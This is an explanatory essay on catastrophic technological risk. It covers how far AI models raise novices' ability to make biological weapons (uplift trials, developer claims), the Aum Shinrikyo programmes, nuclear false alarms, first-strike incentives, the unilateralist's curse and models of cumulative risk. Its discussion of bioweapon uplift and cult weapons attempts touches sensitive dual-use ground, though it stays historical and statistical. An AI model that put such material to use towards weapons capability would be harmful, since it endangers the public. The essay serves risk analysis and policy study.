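The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, cheap method by which ordinary people could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks people will probably find one if research continues under present institutions, though he does not argue for this in detail. He adds that whether a method would be ruinous depends on circumstances as well as the laws of nature. A pathogen that is deadly to one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and a weapon is less dangerous if people invent the defence first. However, some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances.

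### Why skill and murderous intent rarely coincide

The calculation about 10,000 specialists assumed that they are as likely as anyone else to want to kill, which probably overstates the danger from them. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose. If specialists are a tenth as likely as average to be willing to kill, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 is willing falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

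There are exceptions, such as Kaczynski. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on defences against biological weapons, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Such people are rare. David Manheim, who founded a group that studies catastrophic risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. Transformer adds that those who do seldom have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

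Amodei thinks AI could break this pattern. It might guide a person of average ability through a long and difficult process over weeks or months, and help when something went wrong, much as technical support helps people with their computers. A disturbed loner would then have the abilities of a trained virologist without the career and temperament that make virologists unlikely to misuse them. Experts might also be able to do more damage than before.

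Amodei takes most seriously the objection that people may not use such means even if they can. Many violent individuals are too disturbed to carry out a plan that takes months. A disease is also hard to aim at chosen victims, might infect the attacker, and does not suit the military fantasies that attract many killers. Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and ideological terrorists are often patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he expects the danger to add up across millions of people and several years.

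The reply works best for technologies where one successful attack would be enough. For others, the shortage of patient killers offers real protection because it limits the number of attempts. That protection may not last. If tools do more of the work, their users need less patience. Advances in biology might also make it possible to attack chosen groups, which would remove one reason disease is unattractive as a weapon.

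### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive to kill many people and far more resources than any loner. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. At its height in the early 1990s, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, along with property and cash worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Nielsen, it sought weapons that would kill nearly all humans.

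Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for a 2011 study of its weapons programmes. A former graduate student in virology led the biological work. Members tried several times to spread a toxin or a bacterium in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows they killed nobody. In 1993 they sprayed what they took to be anthrax from a rooftop in the city. Neighbours complained about the smell, and scientists later found that the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

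The chemical programme went further. A trained chemist made the nerve agent sarin, and the cult built a plant to produce it by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. An attack in Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people. In March 1995, when the leaders expected a police raid, members hurriedly made another batch and released it in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring many more. The police then shut down the programme.

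Several years of work, plenty of money and a number of science graduates were not enough for the cult to kill on the scale it wanted. Its members could read the scientific literature, but they lacked experience of this particular work and could not ask anyone who had it. They also worked in secret, moved hastily from one project to the next and relied on loyal members instead of recruiting outside experts, so nobody can say how much each of these problems contributed to the failure. This is also only one case, and the chemists were improving when the police stopped them.

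The cult's failure is less reassuring if machines can supply the skill it lacked. A competent adviser might have told the cult that its bacteria were harmless, and robots could eventually do the physical work. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and an automated laboratory carried them out. The cost of making a certain protein fell to $422 a gram, from the $698 that another team had reported. But people chose the problem, set the limits of the experiments and improved some of the ingredients. The company that owned the laboratory, Ginkgo Bioworks, also knew what its machines were making. A cult would have to buy its own robots or deceive somebody who had them.

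### What independent trials have found

Researchers can test how far AI systems already supply such skill by measuring *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with a system's help. Most tests so far have been on paper. The evaluation organization METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for synthesizing viruses and bacteria.

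In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested what novices can do with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave written and computer-based biology problems to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and to 47 people with technical backgrounds. Those who could use LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with LLMs also did better than experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and the novices had ample time. The LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them.

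None of this required laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

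Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Results on individual tasks were more mixed. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of those with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs may have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter. The LLM group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

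The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them, but the actual rates were far lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that if LLMs had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for the models available that summer and for beginners with four hours of training in using them.

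The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, and the researchers set the steps as separate, sometimes simplified, tasks. But an attacker could study at home and take longer than eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

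The difficulty of learning hands-on skills from text may not fully explain the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single LLM, but more than half of the people without LLMs managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. The models were also often wrong, and frequently recommended the wrong materials for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would quickly produce plausible but wrong answers.

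Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models would remove that part, and the lack of uplift in 2025 would be a poor guide to later years. But accurate advice does not guarantee success in the lab, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with the newer models.

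### What developers say about their own models

AI companies have given more worrying assessments, based partly on tests that outsiders cannot check. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested LLMs were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 and several later models with stricter safeguards. He also thinks models are probably close to being able, without safeguards, to help someone with a science or engineering degree but no biology training through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

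The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 per cent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent. Such trials have been very small, with about eight to ten participants according to Zhang and colleagues, and writing a good plan is not the same as making a weapon. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological capability to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

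Developers know their models better than anyone else and can test them without safeguards, but they are judging their own products, and a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its capability. Anthropic does pay for its caution, since the filters that block biological weapons content account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. Anthropic's estimate of a doubling is compatible with the laboratory trial. A tripling lies just outside the interval that Hong and colleagues give for a typical task, though they and Anthropic measured different things.

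Even a reliable figure for uplift would not be enough to work out how likely an attack is, because uplift multiplies a chance that nobody knows. Suppose 80 people tried to make a weapon and each had one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.8 per cent, and a tool that tripled each person's chance would raise it to about 2.4 per cent. The same tool would raise it far more if it also persuaded thousands of people to try.

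### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Martin Rees published a prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future. He said that "bioterror or bioerror" would lead to a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as an attack. Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, and the stake was $400.

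Covid-19 killed well over a million people within six months, enough to satisfy the terms of the bet, but its origin is disputed. Pinker wins if the virus passed to people from animals without a laboratory being involved, and Rees wins if it escaped during research. In 2025 an advisory group of the World Health Organization said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary information. The same year, the CIA leaned towards a research-related origin, with low confidence.

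If Rees won on those grounds, it would show that a biological accident can kill millions, which is a different danger from the one Joy and Amodei describe. No terrorist caused a million casualties with a biological weapon in the 18 years between the prediction and the deadline. That suggests that few people had both the motive and the ability during that period, but it ended before AI systems could give beginners useful laboratory advice.

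## How mistakes and rivalry could end in catastrophe that nobody wants

Rees worded his bet to cover accidents as well as attacks. A technology can kill on a huge scale without anyone wishing it to. Scientists may overlook a danger in their own experiment. A government may launch missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack, or because it fears a rival is about to strike. Millions of people may each add a little to a harm that none of them intends. People with ordinary motives can cause all of these disasters, so they could happen even though would-be mass murderers are rare.

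### Errors that nobody notices

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. He wondered whether it might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the bomb's design, told his superior and ordered further calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first test, in July 1945, confirmed it. When Teller and two colleagues wrote up the reasoning a year later, they still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

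Bostrom compares this calculation with one that went wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But lithium-7 contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

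Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists were wrong about the yield and not about the atmosphere. The comparison is a little unfair, since a safety calculation with a wide margin can be off by a factor of two and still reach the right conclusion. But able people with every reason to be careful missed a nuclear reaction that produced most of the energy.

He calls a technology a *Type-0 vulnerability* if it carries a hidden risk that makes unintended civilizational devastation the default outcome of its discovery. He adds the strict condition that the people in charge must have been willing to go ahead even if they could all have coordinated, because they wrongly thought the benefits were worth the risk. Suppose the wartime physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders might have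 tested it anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first. Rivalry as well as bad luck would then have been a cause of any catastrophe.

### How far to trust a very small number

Physicists have made similar safety calculations for particle colliders, and the risks they arrive at are tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

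P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The second term of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Reducing the report's figure further would hardly change the total.

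One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the rate of serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine that some people feared might turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

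Two researchers found a flaw in that analysis after the collider had been running for five years. It had not allowed for the fact that only survivors can look back at the record. But when the researchers corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so the most important number in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. Their method shows that a figure of one in a billion is probably too confident, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

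They do not think this doubt should stop people from doing anything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but nobody knows of a way it could destroy the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. For experiments that create new conditions, they recommend several independent arguments for safety. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider in Europe. They argued first that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and could swallow the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would already have made them inside dense stars and destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. This second argument would still hold if the physicists were wrong about evaporation.

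### Two false alarms

Nuclear-armed states have to interpret warnings of attack within minutes, which leaves little time to check them. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the American procedure. Satellites look for the heat of missile launches, and radars look for missiles in flight. If one system detects something, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second system detects it too, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch before incoming missiles can disrupt retaliation. The president may have up to half an hour, or almost no time if a submarine has fired from close by. Between 1977 and 1983, officers held from 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences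 a year.

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at American command centres falsely showed Soviet missiles on their way. The missile count jumped to figures such as 200 and 2,000, and differed from one centre to another. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning system, constantly sent test messages to keep its lines open. These messages looked like real warnings but gave the number of missiles as zero, until a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

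Two safeguards had failed by then. The test messages had the same form as real ones, and the equipment did not check them for transmission errors. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific. But officers telephoned NORAD, where data directly from the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. They held a Threat Assessment Conference and took the matter no further.

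The chip failed again three days later, causing another false alarm. According to a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers dealt with it without a Threat Assessment Conference, though some bomber crews again started their engines. In a document published in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the defence secretary told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents and that repairing it and improving the tests cost over $16 million. It also said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

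The second case involved fewer people. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow. Relations with the United States were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that in 1983 the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

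Petrov's computer reported that an American missile had been launched, and then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust, and the software, which should have filtered out such errors, gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and did not expect anyone to start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars then detected no missiles.

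Petrov had no power to launch missiles himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and the Soviet leaders would still have had to believe the report and act on it, perhaps before the radars could show it was false. Much of what people know about that night comes from interviews he gave years later.

### Luck or working safeguards

Historians and political scientists disagree about what such incidents mean. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan argued that nuclear forces are so complicated and their parts so closely linked that accidents are bound to happen, and that an extra safeguard can itself cause one. Exercises, for example, prepare crews to recognize an attack. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes how, on 9 November 1979, a technician mistakenly put a training tape of a large Soviet attack into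 a working NORAD computer. The president's flying command post took off without him. According to the same account, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliation.

Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) is mainly about an accident in Arkansas in 1980, when a repairman dropped a heavy socket that pierced a missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded, but its warhead, the most powerful on any American missile, did not. Schlosser credits engineers for safety devices, but also thinks the country was very lucky. Chatham House, a London research institute, says that individuals have prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol.

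Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, looked at 37 supposed nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", and that the people in charge had nearly always been careful. *Report on Recent False Alerts From the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives his view some support. The senators investigated the alarms of June 1980 and found that NORAD had never called a Missile Attack Conference, as a commentary on the defence site Warrior Maven points out.

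Part of the disagreement is about what counts as luck. Tertrais treats a cautious officer as part of how the system works, while the other side thinks it was lucky that a cautious officer was on duty. A fairer test is whether someone else in the same job would have done the same. In 1979 and 1980, people at several posts compared what they could see and reached the same conclusion, so the outcome did not depend on any one of them. In 1983 the outcome depended more on one person, though perhaps not entirely.

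The facts about close calls are also uncertain. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites one account in which the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In another account, Arkhipov helped to calm the captain, who was never close to launching it. The political scientist Andrew Bennett adds that secrecy leaves the list of close calls biased and incomplete, and that there were presumably more than the public knows about.

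Tertrais seems to be right about how people have treated most false alarms in fairly calm times. In 1979, low tension was one reason officials doubted the warning. We know much less about how they would treat the same warning during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis both countries would be ready to launch if satellites or radars alone reported an attack, which would remove the check that worked best in the American cases.

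### Estimates of the yearly risk

Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war in several ways. The simplest is to divide the number of past nuclear wars by the number of years in which one could have happened. When Baum and colleagues wrote, there had been one in 72 years, or about 1.4 per cent a year. They consider this a poor guide because only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The calculation also leaves out near misses, and the risk changes with political conditions from year to year.

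In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war by multiplying the chances of the steps leading to it. He counted three events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year, that might have led to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and one of the three did. He then guessed that such a crisis would have a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading somebody to use a nuclear weapon, and that this would have a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly chance between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The whole range comes from the last two steps, for which there is no historical record.

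Barrett and colleagues considered only nuclear war by mistake between the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch, and ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median estimate of the chance of such a war was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false warning outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent.

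Oddly, the model's probability for a single route to war is higher than Hellman's overall estimate, partly because of how the model handles events that have never happened. It starts by assuming that the chance of a leader acting on a false warning is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 per cent, and then adjusts for the occasions when no leader did. After eight serious false warnings without a launch, this method would still give an average chance of one in ten that a leader would launch on the ninth. Barrett and colleagues say that some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong.

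Other estimates come from asking experts and forecasters. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median expert saw a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year respectively. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* estimated a 0.35 per cent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year. They thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely way for the conflict to turn nuclear.

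In an earlier survey, from 2005, 79 security specialists were much more pessimistic. Their median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the next ten years, or about 2.2 per cent a year. Most of them had terrorists in mind, and the question covered any attack, however small. No attack happened, but this is only slight evidence against their estimate, because an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times out of five.

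Most of the central estimates fall between about one in 2,000 and one in 50 a year, for events that range from a single bomb to a full-scale war. None of them is an estimate of human extinction. The medians don't show how much individuals disagree. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of being killed by a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the next month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. Carnegie then held three workshops with 36 experts on imaginary crises in 2029, and again found extraordinary uncertainty. The participants disagreed about how wars escalate, which more practice at estimating probabilities would not resolve.

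### Why rivals might strike first

A government may also attack deliberately, without wanting a war, because it is afraid to wait. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if it were struck first, 10 if it struck first, because the enemy could hardly reply, and none if neither side attacked. Striking first then leads to less expected damage whenever the government thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the enemy is about to strike. The enemy can make the same calculation, and because each side knows that the other has a reason to attack out of fear, both become more afraid.

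Now suppose that each country has a *secure second strike*, meaning that it can still retaliate after the worst possible attack. A country that struck first might then lose 90 units, and striking first would make sense only if its government were more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming. Many strategists think that secure second strikes made the Cold War more stable from the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had them. Bostrom notes that before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. A secure second strike also makes false alarms less dangerous, because a leader has time to find out that a warning is false.

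The superpowers protected their ability to retaliate largely by putting missiles in submarines, which were practically impossible to find all at once. For a time the United States also kept armed bombers constantly in the air, but this was expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack if there were enough of them, but that many missiles would also threaten to destroy the other side's missiles.

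Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first might have escaped nearly unharmed, or at least believed they would, and mutual fear could easily have led to all-out war. He calls this a *Type-2a vulnerability*, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. New technology could also create incentives other than fear by making conquest profitable again, for example if it made land or raw materials more valuable.

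The think tank Defense Priorities argues that nuclear war is highly unlikely because everyone expects it to be so terrible. But if that fear were all that mattered, states with secure weapons should have stopped competing for military advantage. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews recent books by Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who all point out that these states, and the United States in particular, have kept competing. Lieber and Press also argue that accurate missiles and better sensors are making nuclear forces easier to destroy, so a state's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack is secure only until a rival can find its submarines.

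Rivals can also endanger the world without attacking anyone. If a government tests a risky technology because it fears coming second, it gets most of the advantage, but everyone shares the risk. Bostrom gives the example of an imagined test with a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and many people see competition among AI developers in the same way.

### Damage from ordinary choices

In a *Type-2b vulnerability*, a great many people or firms each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm devastates civilization, although none of them could do that alone. Suppose that a factory owner saves $1,000 by releasing a gas that does $1 million of damage, spread evenly over eight billion people. The owner's own share of the damage is about a hundredth of a cent. Every owner in this position who cares only about money will release the gas, although each release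 costs the world a thousand times what it saves the owner.

Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". In 2019 he described typical forecasts of 3 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100 without significant efforts to cut emissions. He then imagined a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, in which the same emissions would have caused 15 or 20°C of warming. Fossil fuels could also have been cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy harder to develop. The gases might have built up for decades with little visible effect before temperatures suddenly rose. People would still have driven cars and heated their houses for the same reasons as now.

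The example is imaginary, and Bostrom says that even then warming might not threaten civilization if people could cool the planet artificially. But people chose neither how sensitive the climate is nor how hard it is to build a nuclear bomb. Governments can deal with harms of this kind when the cost is low enough. From 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, once industry had begun to find substitutes, but fossil fuels have been far harder to give up.

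### Well-meaning people acting alone

People can also cause a catastrophe without being selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them could take a step that affects them all. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group.

*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) notes that even if four out of five laboratories decide that a technology is too dangerous, the fifth can still release it. Suppose that five laboratories could each publish a discovery that would do harm if published, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one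 publishes is 41 per cent. With 20 equally careful laboratories, it is 88 per cent.

Szilard faced this problem in 1939, when he asked physicists not to publish results about chain reactions, so that Nazi Germany would not learn of them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris followed normal scientific practice and published anyway, and the attempt at secrecy collapsed for a time.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting against the judgement of the rest of the group. If the five laboratories published only when a majority was in favour, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 41 per cent to just under 1 per cent.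 This works only if their mistakes are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty study, the chance would be 10 per cent under either rule.

Holding back can also do harm. If the discovery were beneficial, each laboratory had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and any of them could veto publication, the chance of a mistaken veto would also be 41 per cent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. Many reformers and whistle-blowers acted against the view of most people around them. But past benefits are a weaker argument for acting without permission when one mistake could be irreversible.

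People can also correct for the curse on their own. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, the problem mostly affects people who do not allow for their own fallibility. Suppose a discovery is initially as likely to be beneficial as harmful, and each laboratory judges correctly nine times in ten. If one laboratory favours publishing, its decision makes a difference only if the other four have decided against it, and in that case the odds are 729 to 1 that the discovery is harmful. A laboratory that reasons this way will not publish, if it knows how many others face the same choice. But if every laboratory held back, a beneficial discovery might never be published.

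### Where better character would help

Kinder scientists would have made the same error in predicting Castle Bravo's yield. A second team using a different method might have helped, if everyone had been patient enough to wait for its answer. Even then, the error would have remained if both teams had ignored lithium-7. Personal qualities can matter a great deal in false alarms, but Petrov needed scepticism and a steady nerve more than sympathy for strangers. More time to decide would help officers of any character. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk of war by mistake would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

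Peaceful leaders could greatly reduce the danger of a first strike, but only if their rivals can tell they are peaceful. A government that doesn't want to attack still frightens its neighbour if its weapons could win a war in an hour. When millions of people cause a harm together, greater concern for others helps mainly when it changes how they vote, and the biases that Persson and Savulescu describe make that change less likely.

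More altruism would not remove the unilateralist's curse, because the curse arises even when everyone in the group is altruistic, as Bostrom and colleagues assume. Extra altruism might even make things worse, if people who care deeply about the world feel obliged to act when others hesitate. They would do better to ask why nobody else has acted already.

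## How small yearly risks add up over time

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk of nuclear war by mistake is 0.9 per cent a year. If the risk stayed at that level for a century, the chance of at least one such war would be about 60 per cent. At 0.3 per cent a year, it would be 26 per cent. The total risk depends on how long people have to live with the yearly risk and on whether it rises or falls.

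If the yearly risk of catastrophe is always h, the chance of getting through t years without one is (1 − h)^t. If the risk changes, it is easier to add up the hazard rates, meaning the chance of catastrophe in each period if it has not happened before. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that hazard rates adding up to H give a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over one year and 1.2 over ten, giving probabilities of about 11 per cent and 70 per cent. Catastrophe is eventually certain if H grows without limit, but people have a chance of avoiding it for ever if H never exceeds some finite total.

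### Sotos's model of many possible attackers

John Sotos, a physician, applied this arithmetic to biotechnology in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019). He supposes that E people or groups can each end civilization, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year. The chance that a given one does not do so in a year is 1 − P. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − P)^E, and the chance that civilization survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey).

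The median survival time is the value of y at which the probability of survival, (1 − P)^(Ey), equals one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 2 / (−E ln(1 − P)). When P is tiny, −ln(1 − P) is very close to P, so the median is about 0.7/(EP). The mean lifetime is 1 / (−E ln(1 − P)), which is always slightly below 1/(EP) because −ln(1 − P) is slightly larger than P. The mean is longer than the median because a few civilizations last a very long time.

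To estimate E, the number of people who might have the skill for such an attack if biology ever made it possible, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. He found about 180,000 authors with five or more papers on genetic techniques. If each of them has one chance in ten million of ending civilization in a given year, the hazard is 1.8 per cent a year and the median survival time is about 39 years. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the median is about 385 years.

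If E and P never change, the share of civilizations still surviving halves with every median lifetime. Half are left after one median lifetime, a quarter after two, and about one in 10²⁴ after 80.

### What the model takes for granted

Sotos's figure of one in ten million for P, the chance that a given specialist destroys civilization in a given year, is pessimistic about how easily biology could be used to do so, even if it seems generous about human nature. If one specialist in a million is willing to destroy civilization, which was Bostrom's guess for people in general, each willing specialist would need a one in ten chance every year of trying and succeeding to match Sotos's figure. P has to account for attacks that fail, or that kill many people without ending civilization, because the model does not represent them separately. If one specialist in a million tried each year and one attempt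 in a thousand succeeded, P would be one in a billion and the median time until civilization's destruction would be about 3,850 years.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate a 0.15 per cent yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. That chance might rise to 1 per cent if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million for each additional epidemic. That would be terrible, but civilization has survived worse. Yet Sotos's two values of P imply a yearly chance of 1.8 or 0.18 per cent that civilization ends. Even the lower figure is above the estimated chance of any lone-attacker epidemic without AI. If that estimate is even roughly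 right, both values of P are too high for the present.

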